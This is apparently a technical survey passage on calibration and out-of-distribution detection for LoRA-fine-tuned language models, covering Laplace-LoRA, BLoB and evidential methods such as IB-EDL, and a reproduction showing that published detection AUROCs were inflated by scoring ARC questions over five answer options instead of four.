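| Accuracy, MAP | 91.7% | 95.5% | 90.2% | 53.5% | 53.3% |
| Calibration error, MAP | 6.6 | 3.3 | 7.9 | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| Calibration error, Laplace-LoRA | 1.9 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Calibration error, BLoB | 2.2 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 16.2 | 16.9 |
| Calibration error, ScalaBL | 2.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 16.9 | 16.3 |

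All three methods are better calibrated than the MAP baseline on every set, and the differences among them are small except on physics. On chemistry, the MAP model's negative log-likelihood is 1.52, again worse than assigning equal probability to every answer, compared with 1.11 for Laplace-LoRA, 1.26 for ScalaBL and 1.32 for BLoB. ARC-Easy is barely a shift for this model, since the MAP version answers it more accurately than OBQA, with half the calibration error.

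*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes both LoRA matrices random. It generates each one from a much smaller random matrix through learned projections, and a normalizing flow (an invertible learned transformation) lets the small matrix's distribution be non-Gaussian. Each draw gives different weights, and the disagreement between draws indicates the uncertainty. The method adds about 0.42 million trainable parameters and takes about 1.2 times as long to train as ordinary LoRA.

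Lin and colleagues report that their largest reductions were 84% in calibration error and 76% in negative log-likelihood, with competitive accuracy on both ID and OOD sets. Training also used label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct answer from 1 to about 0.9 and shares the rest among the other answers. This makes a model less confident even without Bayesian treatment, so a comparison is fair only if the baselines use the same smoothing.

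### What 100 questions can measure

The chemistry and physics sets that Samplawski and colleagues use have only about 100 questions each. Their Llama2-7B models answered roughly 30% of the physics questions correctly. The standard error from the choice of questions is therefore √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or 4.6 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 21% to 39%, which includes the 25% expected from guessing. The eight methods' accuracies range from 28.0% to 31.6%. Because the methods are tested on largely the same questions, the differences between them are somewhat less noisy than the separate values, but the set is too small to rank them by accuracy.

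The standard deviations in the table show how the result changes with the seed while the questions stay fixed, so they do not include this error. ScalaBL's physics accuracy on Llama2-7B has a standard deviation of 0.6 points over three seeds, which could make the measurement look precise.

Small test sets also inflate calibration error, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy add up across bins instead of cancelling out. Samplawski and colleagues use 15 bins. If a perfectly calibrated model's confidences were spread evenly between 0.25 and 1, each bin fully inside that range would hold about nine of the 100 questions, and the expected calibration error would be about 11 points, even though the true error is zero. Laplace-LoRA's 11.9 points on physics may therefore be close to what a perfectly calibrated model would score. The MAP baseline's 21.5 points are harder to explain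 by chance.

The methods may not have been tested on the same questions. BLoB's average chemistry accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B is 54.69%. With eight seeds and 100 questions, that would require 437.5 correct answers out of 800. It matches 420 out of 768, or eight runs on 96 questions, perhaps because the evaluation code dropped an incomplete final batch. The averages for ordinary fine-tuning are consistent with 100 questions. At accuracies near 50%, four missing questions could change the result by about two points, more than most of the differences between methods on this set.

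### Why good calibration does not imply good detection

Calibration error and likelihood are computed separately for each benchmark, without comparing ID with OOD scores, so none of these results is a detection score.

For some pairs of benchmarks, better calibration can make detection harder. Yang and colleagues' Laplace-LoRA models answered 78.9% of OBQA questions and 78.5% of ARC-Easy questions correctly. A perfectly calibrated model with these accuracies would have nearly the same average confidence on both sets, which gives a detector little to distinguish them by. A model that was too cautious on ARC-Easy would probably separate the sets more reliably, but its calibration scores would be worse.

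The calibration tables bear indirectly on detection because they limit how high a model's average confidence can be. Average confidence on a set is at most accuracy plus calibration error, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every bin. Yang and colleagues' MAP models are plausibly overconfident in this way, in which case their average confidence would be 94.8% on OBQA, 93.5% on ARC-Easy, 90.1% on ARC-Challenge and between 73% and 83% on the MMLU subjects. Average maximum probability would then be only slightly lower on the near sets than on OBQA, but considerably lower on the far ones. These averages do not determine an AUROC, which depends on how much the scores overlap.

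### Evidential training with an information bottleneck

Li and colleagues do measure detection, as one of several tests of IB-EDL. Their starting point is that ordinary EDL training pushes evidence ever higher. For a question with K options, let *p*_j be the expected probability α_j/S of option j, and let *y*_j be 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The main part of the EDL loss is the expected squared error under the Dirichlet distribution, which simplifies to

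Σ (*y*_j − *p*_j)² + (1 − Σ *p*_j²)/(S + 1).

The first term is the error of the expected probabilities, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution around them. (Li and colleagues print a longer version with α_j + 1 where the variance formula has S + 1, apparently a misprint.)

The parameters (7, 1, 1, 1) from the earlier worked example give a loss of 0.164 if option A is correct. Doubling them to (14, 2, 2, 2) leaves the probabilities unchanged but nearly halves the variance, so the loss falls to 0.143. If option A is wrong, the same doubling lowers the loss from 1.364 to 1.343. More evidence in the same proportions therefore lowers the squared-error loss whether or not the answer is right.

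EDL penalizes evidence for wrong options by setting the correct option's Dirichlet parameter to 1, then comparing the resulting distribution with a flat one, in which every parameter is 1. This penalty doesn't limit evidence for the correct option, so a model fine-tuned on a few thousand questions can learn to assign a very large amount of evidence to almost every question.

IB-EDL replaces that penalty with one taken from the information bottleneck, a principle from the late 1990s for learning compact representations. If X is the input, Y the answer and Z some internal representation, the aim is to maximise

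I(Z; Y) − β I(Z; X),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A good Z keeps what helps to predict the answer and discards the rest of the question. The weight β sets how strongly training favours discarding.

Neither quantity is practical to compute exactly, so researchers optimise bounds on them. Earlier work usually took Z from a middle layer, and the later layers learned an approximate mapping from Z to the answer. Li and colleagues point out that this approximation can make the bound on I(Z; Y) invalid. They use the answer logits as Z instead. A fixed formula (SoftPlus, add 1, divide by the sum) then converts the logits to answer probabilities, so this step needs no approximation.

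In practice, the model's output layer produces two numbers for each option, a mean μ_j and a spread σ_j. Training then takes these steps for every question:

1. Draw 20 random sets of logits from normal distributions with these means and spreads.
2. Turn each set into Dirichlet parameters and compute the squared-error loss above.
3. Average the 20 losses.
4. Add β times the penalty ½ Σ (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − 2 ln σ_j).

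The penalty sums, over the answer options, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between distributions) from each option's normal distribution to the standard normal. An option adds nothing when μ_j is 0 and σ_j is 1. With σ_j unchanged, a mean of 2 adds 2 to the penalty and a mean of 6 adds 18, which discourages very large evidence. At test time, the published procedure averages 20 sampled sets of logits before computing the scores. Li and colleagues put the extra computation below 2%.

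Because the penalty depends on μ_j², it also discourages strongly negative logits. If all four means are 0, SoftPlus gives evidence of 0.69 for each option, and the uncertainty mass is 0.59. An uncertainty mass of 0.98 would require all four means to be about −4, which adds 32 to the sum. The bottleneck therefore discourages near-total uncertainty as well as extreme confidence. Like ordinary EDL, the method trains only on ID questions.

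### The published AUROCs

Li and colleagues compare IB-EDL with eight other methods. The MAP baseline, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble and Laplace-LoRA do not use evidence. The other four are ordinary EDL and three of its variants. VID trains the model to predict a Dirichlet distribution that matches a target distribution, and Li and colleagues show that methods of this type are a special case of their framework. I-EDL changes the training objective with Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive a distribution is to its parameters. R-EDL replaces the 1 that EDL adds to each option's evidence with an adjustable number.

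The benchmark uses Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, fine-tuned on OBQA with each method, and takes ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and CSQA as OOD sets. The AUROCs below are the published averages over three runs for Llama3-8B. MP is maximum probability, and UM is uncertainty mass, which only the evidential methods provide.

| Method | ARC-Challenge, MP | ARC-Challenge, UM | ARC-Easy, MP | ARC-Easy, UM | CSQA, MP | CSQA, UM |
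|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.631 | – | 0.581 | – | 0.644 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.628 | – | 0.583 | – | 0.641 | – |
| Deep ensemble | 0.627 | – | 0.582 | – | 0.638 | – |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.621 | – | 0.561 | – | 0.633 | – |
| EDL | 0.820 | 0.790 | 0.788 | 0.748 | 0.811 | 0.776 |
| VID | 0.889 | 0.900 | 0.876 | 0.900 | 0.887 | 0.844 |
| I-EDL | 0.813 | 0.785 | 0.783 | 0.748 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
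| R-EDL | 0.758 | 0.736 | 0.715 | 0.688 | 0.706 | 0.674 |
| IB-EDL | 0.889 | 0.926 | 0.881 | 0.948 | 0.892 | 0.855 |

IB-EDL has the highest value in every column, though VID ties with it on ARC-Challenge when scored by maximum probability. IB-EDL also ranks first throughout on Llama2-7B. Li and colleagues report that it remains the best detector under larger shifts and stays well calibrated on OOD sets. They conclude that it outperforms both evidential and non-evidential competitors.

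IB-EDL's AUROC of 0.948 against ARC-Easy, measured by uncertainty mass, should have looked suspicious even before anyone re-scored the models. The model answers 89.0% of OBQA questions correctly, so a perfect error detector would have an AUROC of only 0.945 even if the model got every ARC-Easy question wrong. A model that does well on OBQA should not do nearly that badly on ARC-Easy, so the 0.948 cannot come mainly from detecting the model's errors.

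By uncertainty mass, IB-EDL separates ARC-Easy from OBQA better than it separates ARC-Challenge from OBQA, although ARC-Easy is the easier set. The MAP baseline shows the opposite pattern, with 0.581 for ARC-Easy and 0.631 for ARC-Challenge, as one would expect from a score that follows difficulty.

In these results, uncertainty mass is usually a weaker OOD score than maximum probability, even though it is supposed to be the advantage of evidential models. Maximum probability has the higher AUROC in 23 of 30 comparisons, which cover five evidential methods, two base models and three OOD sets. The exceptions include the IB-EDL results on both parts of ARC, which are the highest AUROCs in the paper.

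The results show no sign that Laplace-LoRA's better calibration helped it detect out-of-distribution inputs. It reduced the MAP baseline's calibration error on OBQA from 10.5 to 5.3 points with Llama3-8B and from 17.8 to 10.7 with Llama2-7B, but its AUROC was lower than the baseline's in all six comparisons. Most of the gaps in AUROC are small, and three runs may not be enough to establish them.

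### How far the rankings carry over

A comparison table from one fine-tuning benchmark can rank methods under the same conditions. Every method starts from the same pretrained model, trains on the same questions and is tested on the same OOD sets, so an AUROC difference within a column cannot come from an easier benchmark. The ranking may still change with a different pretrained model, training set or OOD set.

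The ranking of methods changes with the base model. With ARC-Challenge as the OOD set and maximum probability as the score, ordinary EDL has a published AUROC of 0.684 on Llama2-7B, below the MAP baseline's 0.761. On Llama3-8B, EDL has 0.820 and the MAP baseline 0.631. R-EDL also falls slightly below the MAP baseline on Llama2-7B when the OOD set is ARC-Easy or CSQA. Testing only Llama2-7B would have made both methods look much worse.

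Stronger evidence that the fine-tuning benchmark matters comes from Samplawski and colleagues, though they measured calibration on held-out questions rather than out-of-distribution detection. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on several benchmarks and tested each version on the benchmark it was fine-tuned on. With OBQA, Laplace-LoRA had the lowest calibration error of all the methods, 1.9 points compared with 6.6 for the MAP baseline. With ARC-Easy it had the highest, 33.8 compared with 4.1, which an experiment on OBQA alone would not have shown.

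The failure must be mostly underconfidence. The model answered 95.3% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, so overconfidence could account for at most 4.7 points of the error. The model was probably underconfident because the Gaussian distribution around the weights was too wide, which flattened the averaged probabilities far too much.

Even the same method, base model and benchmark can give very different results in different papers. These are the calibration errors for Llama2-7B fine-tuned and tested on ARC-Easy:

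| Paper | MAP | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 13.4 | 5.4 |
| Li and colleagues | 13.7 | 25.0 |
| Samplawski and colleagues | 11.8 | 33.3 |

The MAP baseline is roughly the same across the papers, but Laplace-LoRA more than halves the error in the first and makes it much worse in the other two. Samplawski and colleagues ran the MAP baseline themselves at 16-bit precision but copied their Laplace-LoRA value from Wang and colleagues, who stored the frozen weights at 8-bit precision, so even results in the same table can come from different set-ups. Combining columns from different papers could make Laplace-LoRA look either better or worse than the baseline.

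Tuning can also affect a ranking, because a method tuned for each model and dataset has an advantage over one that runs with settings made for another network. Li and colleagues used the competing methods' original implementations and settings where available, but the evidential methods had mostly been developed on much smaller networks. IB-EDL needs a suitable β. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026), which combines the logits of two fine-tuned models, includes Laplace-LoRA, BLoB and IB-EDL in its comparisons and tunes β separately for every model and dataset.

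Examining how much the detection results depend on OBQA would have taken fairly little extra work, because Li and colleagues had already fine-tuned models on six benchmarks for their calibration tests: OBQA, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, CSQA, the science questions of SciQ and the reading-comprehension questions of RACE. Using each as the ID set and the other five as OOD sets would give 30 ordered pairs, and their main detection table covers three. The reverse test, with ARC-Easy as the ID set and OBQA as the OOD set, would have been particularly useful. If a model fine-tuned on OBQA is less confident on ARC-Easy because the questions are unfamiliar, a model fine-tuned on ARC-Easy should be less confident on OBQA. If instead the same benchmark gets the higher scores regardless of which of the two the model was fine-tuned on, the score reflects something about the questions themselves, such as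 their difficulty or format.

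## Re-scoring a published comparison with the right number of answer options

The highest AUROCs that Li and colleagues published are mostly due to a difference in the number of answer options. Their code scored OBQA questions over four options and ARC questions over five, although 99.52% of ARC questions have four. McNamara found the discrepancy while trying to reproduce the results, then scored the same models again with four options throughout. IB-EDL's AUROC against ARC-Easy, measured by uncertainty mass, fell from 0.961 to 0.596.

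### How the error came to light

McNamara used the released code to train one Llama3-8B model with ordinary EDL and one with IB-EDL, and did the same with the independent implementation. All four models were trained with the same settings and seed. They answered 87.6% to 88.6% of OBQA questions correctly, close to the published accuracies.

The detection results did not match as well. With the released code, IB-EDL's AUROC by uncertainty mass was 0.967 against ARC-Challenge and 0.961 against ARC-Easy, somewhat above the published 0.926 and 0.948. The independent implementation gave 0.631 and 0.545. Because the models had similar accuracy, McNamara suspected that this large gap came from a difference in the evaluation and inspected the code that prepares the datasets. It set n_labels, the number of answer options, to 5 for both parts of ARC.

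| Benchmark | Actual options | Released code | Independent implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy | 4, with rare exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| CSQA | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| MMLU mathematics | 4 | 4 | 4 |

CSQA questions really do have a fifth option, so the mismatch exists even when the code is correct. Setting the correct option count for each benchmark therefore fixes the ARC tests but does not change the CSQA test.

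The AUROCs in this section come from the second version of McNamara's paper, which replaced many of the values in the first.

### What a fifth option does to the scores

For an ARC question, the released code reads the model's logits for the letters A to E, even though the prompt only has options A to D. SoftPlus turns any logit into a positive number, so E always gets some evidence and a Dirichlet parameter above 1.

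The parameters in the earlier worked example were (7, 1, 1, 1). If E gets evidence of 0.5, its parameter is 1.5 and the sum S rises from 10 to 11.5. Maximum probability then falls from 0.7 to 0.609, and uncertainty mass rises from 4/10 to 5/11.5, or 0.435. The model looks less confident by both scores, although its output for the four real options is the same.

Adding a fifth option, E, raises the uncertainty mass when its parameter, α_E, is below the average of the other four, and lowers it when α_E is above that average. The mass stays the same when 5/(S + α_E) = 4/S, which simplifies to α_E = S/4, where S is the sum of the other four parameters. In the example, the average is 2.5. A model is unlikely to put much evidence on a letter that the prompt does not offer, so α_E will usually be below average.

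This change does not apply to OBQA questions. The released code therefore made ARC questions look less familiar than OBQA questions, even if the model's output was the same for both.

### Adding an empty option to every question

McNamara proves two propositions that separate a harmless change in K from a harmful one. The harmless change adds *m* options without any evidence to every question, ID and OOD alike. Each empty option has a parameter of 1, so K and S both grow by *m*, and the uncertainty mass changes from

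u = K/S to u′ = (K + *m*)/(S + *m*).

Since S = K/u, the new value can be written in terms of the old one:

u′ = u(K + *m*)/(K + *m*u).

This expression increases with u and contains nothing else that varies between questions, so the order of the questions, the AUROC and the AUPR all stay the same. There is also a shorter proof. When K is the same for every question, the old and new uncertainty masses both depend only on S and fall as S rises, so both put the questions in the same order.

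For example, the parameters (7, 1, 1, 1) and (14, 2, 2, 2) have uncertainty masses of 0.4 and 0.2. Adding an empty fifth option raises these to 0.455 and 0.238, but the first is still larger.

The proof does not apply to maximum probability. The parameters (7, 1, 1, 1) give a maximum probability of 0.7, and (13.8, 2.2, 2, 2) give 0.69. Adding an empty option to each question adds 1 to each total, so the values become 7/11 = 0.636 and 13.8/21 = 0.657, and their order reverses. An empty option lowers the maximum probability proportionally more when a question has less total evidence. A tester who scores by maximum probability should therefore leave out options that do not exist, even if every question gets the same number of them.

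The proposition also does not make a four-option benchmark comparable with a five-option one. A model assigns some evidence to a real fifth answer, and the amount depends on the question.

### Raising K for the OOD questions alone

The harmful change leaves S as it is and puts a larger K in the numerator for OOD questions only. If K goes from 4 to 5, then

5/S = (5/4) × (4/S),

so every OOD uncertainty mass is multiplied by 1.25. ID values do not change.

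Multiplying the OOD values by 1.25 can raise the AUROC because it reorders some pairs of ID and OOD questions. Suppose an ID question has an uncertainty mass of 0.22 and an OOD question has 0.20. The detector has ranked them wrongly, so the pair counts as 0. After the multiplication, the OOD value is 0.25 and the pair counts as 1. Pairs that were already in the right order stay that way. Apart from ties, the AUROC therefore rises by the share of pairs in which the ID value exceeded the OOD value by less than 25%.

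In the independent implementation, this change raised ordinary EDL's AUROC against ARC-Challenge from 0.581 to 0.859, so about 28% of all pairs were close enough for it to reverse their order. IB-EDL's AUROC against ARC-Easy rose from 0.545 to 0.972, which means the share of pairs ranked wrongly fell from 45.5% to 2.8%. IB-EDL's uncertainty masses must lie close together, because artificially raising the OOD values by 25% lifts nearly all of them above the ID values. This is probably because its training penalises both very large and very small amounts of evidence.

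In subjective logic, the belief masses and the uncertainty mass must add up to 1, so changing only the numerator gives a number that is no longer an uncertainty mass. For (7, 1, 1, 1), the belief masses sum to 0.6, and adding 5/10 brings the total to 1.1. The change is useful for testing how sensitive the AUROC is to K, but it differs from what the released code did. That code added the model's actual evidence for E to S, so the size of the change varied from question to question.

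### The isolating experiment

McNamara tested the propositions on ordinary EDL, with OBQA as the ID set and ARC-Challenge as the OOD set. Only the number of empty options changed, while the model and its evidence for options A to D stayed the same.

| Options scored for OBQA | Options scored for ARC-Challenge | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.581 | 0.346 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.851 | 0.853 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
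| 4 | 7 | 0.914 | 0.929 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.926 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.581 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.581 | 0.346 |

Adding one empty answer option to only the OOD examples makes a weak detector look good. Further options improve its score less, because fewer wrongly ordered pairs remain. Adding the same number of empty options to the in-distribution and OOD examples does not change the AUROC or the AUPR.

This experiment increases both S and K, so it multiplies each OOD value by 1.25 × S/(S + 1), which is slightly less than 1.25. The factor is 1.14 when S is 10 and 1.19 when S is 20. This is why the AUROC is lower here (0.851) than when only the numerator changes (0.859).

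### The corrected AUROCs

The table gives AUROCs by uncertainty mass for Llama3-8B, first with five options on the OOD side and then with four on both sides.

| OOD set | EDL, released code | IB-EDL, released code | EDL, independent | IB-EDL, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.866 → 0.601 | 0.967 → 0.670 | 0.859 → 0.581 | 0.976 → 0.631 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.855 → 0.546 | 0.961 → 0.596 | 0.840 → 0.494 | 0.972 → 0.545 |
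| CSQA | 0.873 → 0.650 | 0.941 → 0.597 | 0.845 → 0.593 | 0.962 → 0.687 |
| MMLU mathematics | 0.951 → 0.918 | 0.979 → 0.865 | 0.952 → 0.898 | 0.939 → 0.723 |

The strong results disappear on both parts of ARC, where the corrected values are between 0.494 and 0.670. The AUPR falls even further. For IB-EDL against ARC-Easy in the released code, it drops from 0.943 to 0.238, compared with about 0.174 for a random score.

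Maximum probability has the same problem in the released code, where the probability of E comes out of the total. IB-EDL's AUROC with maximum probability falls from 0.937 to 0.674 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.933 to 0.595 on ARC-Easy. In the independent implementation, maximum probability on ARC stays the same because the K = 5 test changes only the numerator of the uncertainty mass.

The 0.979 for MMLU mathematics comes from scoring with a fifth option, which McNamara added to find out how a mismatch affects a far shift. The released code already used four options for this dataset. With four options, the score drops to 0.865. This drop is smaller than on ARC because the two sets of scores overlap less to begin with, so there are fewer wrongly ordered pairs for the extra option to correct.

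The mathematics result is also the best evidence that these models detect anything. If a model answered 88% of OBQA questions correctly and did no better than guessing on mathematics, a perfect error detector would have an AUROC of about 0.82. In the released code, both methods exceed 0.82 with either score. The models' confidence on mathematics questions must therefore be lower than errors alone can explain. The unfamiliar subject could be the cause, but so could symbols, numerical answers or difficulty.

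With the wrong option count, the results also put the benchmarks in an implausible order. In the independent implementation, IB-EDL's AUROC was highest against ARC-Challenge (0.976) and lowest against mathematics (0.939), the set furthest from OBQA. After the correction, the values range from 0.545 for ARC-Easy to 0.723 for mathematics, in the order one would expect from the subjects.

After the correction, there is little reason to prefer uncertainty mass to maximum probability. For ordinary EDL on ARC, the two scores' AUROCs differ by no more than 0.002 in either implementation, which is expected if most of the evidence falls on one option. For IB-EDL on mathematics, uncertainty mass is clearly worse, with an AUROC of 0.865 against 0.914 for maximum probability in the released code, and 0.723 against 0.870 in the independent implementation.

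### Why the CommonsenseQA correction is less clean

On ARC, the correction is to score the same questions again with one fewer letter. This doesn't work on CSQA, where option E is a real answer and sometimes the correct one, so McNamara removed the questions whose correct answer was E and scored the rest over A to D. The share of ID questions in the mixture rose from 0.291 to 0.337, which means the OOD set shrank from about 1,220 questions to about 980.

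The fall from 0.941 to 0.597 for IB-EDL in the released code therefore combines the effects of changing the number of options and testing on different questions. If the makers of CSQA placed correct answers at random, the removed fifth of the questions should resemble the rest, and removing it should hardly change the AUROC.

Removing a wrong answer from the remaining questions may matter more. Some of the model's probability had gone to E, and it now goes to the other four options. If the model hesitated between A and E on a question, it now confidently prefers A. This raises confidence on the OOD questions beyond the arithmetic effect of a smaller K, so the corrected AUROC may understate how unfamiliar the original questions were to the model.

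Whether a tester should correct the CSQA result is debatable, because the fifth option is a real difference from OBQA and could be counted as part of the shift. But a program that only counted the options would have an AUROC of 1 on this pair of benchmarks, so an AUROC of 0.94 from a fine-tuned language model is no sign that the model's uncertainty is informative.

### Why normalised entropy does not repair the error

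Maximum entropy increases with the number of answer options, from 2 bits for four options to 2.32 bits for five. A common remedy is to divide entropy by log₂ K, where K is the number of options, so that equal probabilities always give 1. In the independent implementation, this score has the same AUROC on ARC with and without the mismatch. This is only limited evidence that the score is robust to a mismatch, because the mismatch in that implementation does not change the probabilities used to compute the entropy.

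The released code does change the probabilities. With the parameters (7, 1, 1, 1), the entropy is 1.357 bits and the normalised entropy is 0.678. Adding an empty fifth option changes the probabilities to 7/11 and four times 1/11, which raises the entropy to 1.673 bits. Dividing by the five-option maximum of 2.32 bits gives 0.720, which is still higher than the four-option score because normalisation adjusts for the maximum entropy but doesn't remove the probability assigned to the extra option.

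McNamara's measurements agree with this. For IB-EDL against ARC-Easy in the released code, normalised entropy has an AUROC of 0.906 with five options and 0.595 with four. The fifth option therefore inflates the AUROC by 0.311, slightly less than the 0.338 for maximum probability. The reliable fix is to leave out the fifth option, E, before computing any score.

### Below chance with Qwen3.5-9B

McNamara tested Qwen3.5-9B-Base with the independent implementation.

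| OOD set | EDL, uncertainty mass | EDL, maximum probability | IB-EDL, uncertainty mass | IB-EDL, maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.872 → 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.987 → 0.483 | 0.489 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.863 → 0.376 | 0.377 | 0.985 → 0.406 | 0.394 |
| CSQA | 0.885 → 0.657 | 0.912 → 0.656 | 0.939 → 0.666 | 0.960 → 0.657 |
| MMLU mathematics | 0.945 → 0.881 | 0.882 | 0.961 → 0.717 | 0.925 |

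Arrows again point from the mismatched value to the corrected one, and a single value means the correction did not change it. IB-EDL's mismatched score of 0.985 against ARC-Easy looks like nearly perfect detection, but its corrected score is below chance.

Reversing the score would turn 0.376 into 0.624, but it would also turn 0.881 on mathematics into 0.119. No single direction works for both sets, and a tester would already have to know where the questions came from to choose the right one.

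Difficulty is the obvious explanation, but it can't be checked directly because McNamara gives Qwen3.5's accuracy only for OBQA. Qwen2.5-7B, an older model from the same family, allows a rough comparison. With the accuracies that Samplawski and colleagues measured for it, the accuracy-gap formula gives a perfect error detector an AUROC of 0.48 against ARC-Easy and 0.51 against ARC-Challenge.

The order is right, with ARC-Easy lower, but the measured values are lower than errors alone can explain. If Qwen3.5 answers about 95% of ARC-Easy questions correctly, roughly nine in ten pairs consist of two right answers. The AUROC therefore depends mostly on which right answer the model gives more confidently, and that is often the answer to the exam question.

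Difficulty could still be the cause if easier questions produce more confident right answers. Clearer wording in school exams, or more copies of the ARC questions in the pretraining text, could also be the cause. Comparing confidence only on correctly answered questions, grouped by an independent measure of difficulty, would help to tell these causes apart.

The Llama3-8B results fit the same pattern less closely. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary MAP models on each benchmark separately, accuracy was 92.3% on ARC-Easy, 88.6% on OBQA and 79.7% on ARC-Challenge. These accuracies don't measure transfer from OBQA, but they suggest that ARC-Easy is the easiest of the three for Llama3-8B as well. In every set-up McNamara tested, the corrected AUROC is lower for ARC-Easy than for ARC-Challenge. Difficulty therefore seems to affect which benchmark has the higher AUROC, but it does not explain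 why the AUROC against ARC-Easy is near or above 0.5 for Llama3-8B and well below it for Qwen3.5.

### How the setting spread

McNamara traces the five-option setting for ARC to a dataset configuration file in the Laplace-LoRA code. The same setting appears in the code for IB-EDL and for C-LoRA, a later fine-tuning method presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference.

A plausible reason for the original choice is that fifteen ARC questions have five options, and a program that allows for five letters can process every question. In a model fine-tuned and tested on ARC, the unused letter appears on both sides and probably does little harm. The setting becomes a problem when someone reuses it to compare ARC with a benchmark scored over four letters.

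The setting's effect depends on what a study measured. Yang and colleagues did not compute a detection AUROC for Laplace-LoRA, so the setting could not have inflated one. It might have lowered confidence slightly on ARC, making an overconfident model look better calibrated there, but nobody has reported the size of that effect.

*Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* uses the official Laplace-LoRA package and follows the IB-EDL implementation. Such reuse can carry an error in shared code into later papers. It does not establish that this paper's experiments use five options for ARC, because a dataset's configuration is separate from the training method.

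The in-distribution and OOD sets can also have different option counts in studies that share no code. In an earlier version of the paper, McNamara points to a 2025 study of evidential language models by Nemani and colleagues, who trained on Amazon reviews with two classes and used Yahoo questions with ten classes as the OOD set. They measured uncertainty by entropy and mutual information, not by uncertainty mass. Entropy can reach at most 1 bit with two classes but 3.32 bits with ten, so part of any difference between the sets may come from the number of classes.

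### What happens to IB-EDL's calibration

The error does not affect the calibration results on OBQA, where training and testing both use four options. McNamara found that IB-EDL remained well calibrated and does not dispute its value for calibration.

| Set-up | Calibration error, EDL | Calibration error, IB-EDL | Neg. log-likelihood, EDL | Neg. log-likelihood, IB-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, released code | 4.3 | 3.1 | 0.442 | 0.453 |
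| Llama3-8B, independent | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.425 | 0.439 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, independent | 5.0 | 2.7 | 0.246 | 0.268 |

IB-EDL has a lower calibration error than ordinary EDL in all three set-ups, but a worse likelihood. Its calibration advantage is smaller than the published one for Llama3-8B, where the error was 8.3 percentage points for EDL and 2.3 for IB-EDL. These results support the claim that IB-EDL is well calibrated, but give weaker support to the claim that it is much better than ordinary EDL.

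### Whether the rankings survive

The setting can distort comparisons between methods within a study, although McNamara argues that it "does not differentially affect the relative comparisons" because each study applied it to every method. If that were right, only the absolute AUROCs, and comparisons between datasets or papers, would be unreliable. But the proposition about raising K for OOD questions implies that the same multiplication raises the AUROC by different amounts, depending on how many pairs of scores lie close together. In the independent implementation, the multiplication raised the AUROC on ARC-Challenge by 0.278 for ordinary EDL and 0.345 for IB-EDL.

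By uncertainty mass, IB-EDL stays ahead of ordinary EDL on both parts of ARC in all three set-ups after the correction, but its lead shrinks from between 0.10 and 0.13 to between 0.02 and 0.07. On CSQA, IB-EDL led by 0.941 to 0.873 in the released code, with the mismatch, and trails by 0.597 to 0.650 after the correction, although the correction is confounded, which makes this reversal less certain. On mathematics with matched options, ordinary EDL is ahead by uncertainty mass in all three set-ups, by 0.053 to 0.175, but IB-EDL is ahead by maximum probability in two of the three. Li and colleagues' conclusion that IB-EDL detects larger shifts best therefore depends on which score is used.

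The larger doubt concerns evidential against non-evidential methods. The published results for Llama3-8B put the evidential methods far ahead of the MAP baseline by maximum probability, under the same settings. Set beside McNamara's corrected values, that lead nearly vanishes:

| OOD set | MAP, published | EDL, published | EDL, corrected rerun | IB-EDL, published | IB-EDL, corrected rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
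| ARC-Challenge | 0.631 | 0.820 | 0.603 | 0.889 | 0.674 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.581 | 0.788 | 0.547 | 0.881 | 0.595 |
| CSQA | 0.644 | 0.811 | 0.648 | 0.892 | 0.624 |

The error may thus have favoured evidential methods, possibly because of how they count options. In a Dirichlet model, every option adds at least 1 to S, however low its logit, whereas an option with a very low logit adds almost nothing to the denominator of a softmax. Suppose the logits are 8 for A, 0 for B, C and D, and −4 for E. Counting E raises the odds against answer A by 20% in the evidential model and by 0.6% in the softmax. A fifth letter could therefore push ARC questions well down the evidential ranking while hardly moving them in the MAP baseline's ranking.

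This inference rests on numbers that are not fully comparable. McNamara did not train a MAP model, so the table compares uncorrected baselines with corrected evidential scores from different runs. The CSQA row also compares different sets of questions. A MAP model's logits for E may be higher than in the example. In that case, its published AUROCs are inflated too, and the evidential methods would keep more of their lead.

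The Llama2-7B results give some reason to suspect this. The published MAP baseline had an AUROC of 0.722 against ARC-Easy, but a perfect error detector would score only 0.51, given the accuracies that Yang and colleagues measured for the same base model. Something other than errors therefore separated the two sets, and the extra letter is one possible cause. If so, the MAP baseline also gained from the mismatch, and the bias towards evidential methods was smaller on that model.

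McNamara's corrections also cover only two evidential methods and one seed. That is enough to establish the inflation, which the algebra predicts and which appears in both implementations and with both base models, but not to rank methods whose corrected AUROCs differ by a few hundredths. VID, which came close to IB-EDL in the published results, has no corrected score, and neither do I-EDL, R-EDL, Laplace-LoRA or the deep ensemble. Anyone who still has the fine-tuned weights could obtain those scores by rerunning the ARC questions through each model and using only the logits for A to D.

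## Repeated runs and what three seeds can show

McNamara's corrected AUROCs come from one training run per method. Li and colleagues averaged three runs and reported a standard deviation with each mean. Judging whether a gap of a few hundredths between two methods is real requires knowing how much each AUROC would vary across repeated runs, which depends on what changes between them.
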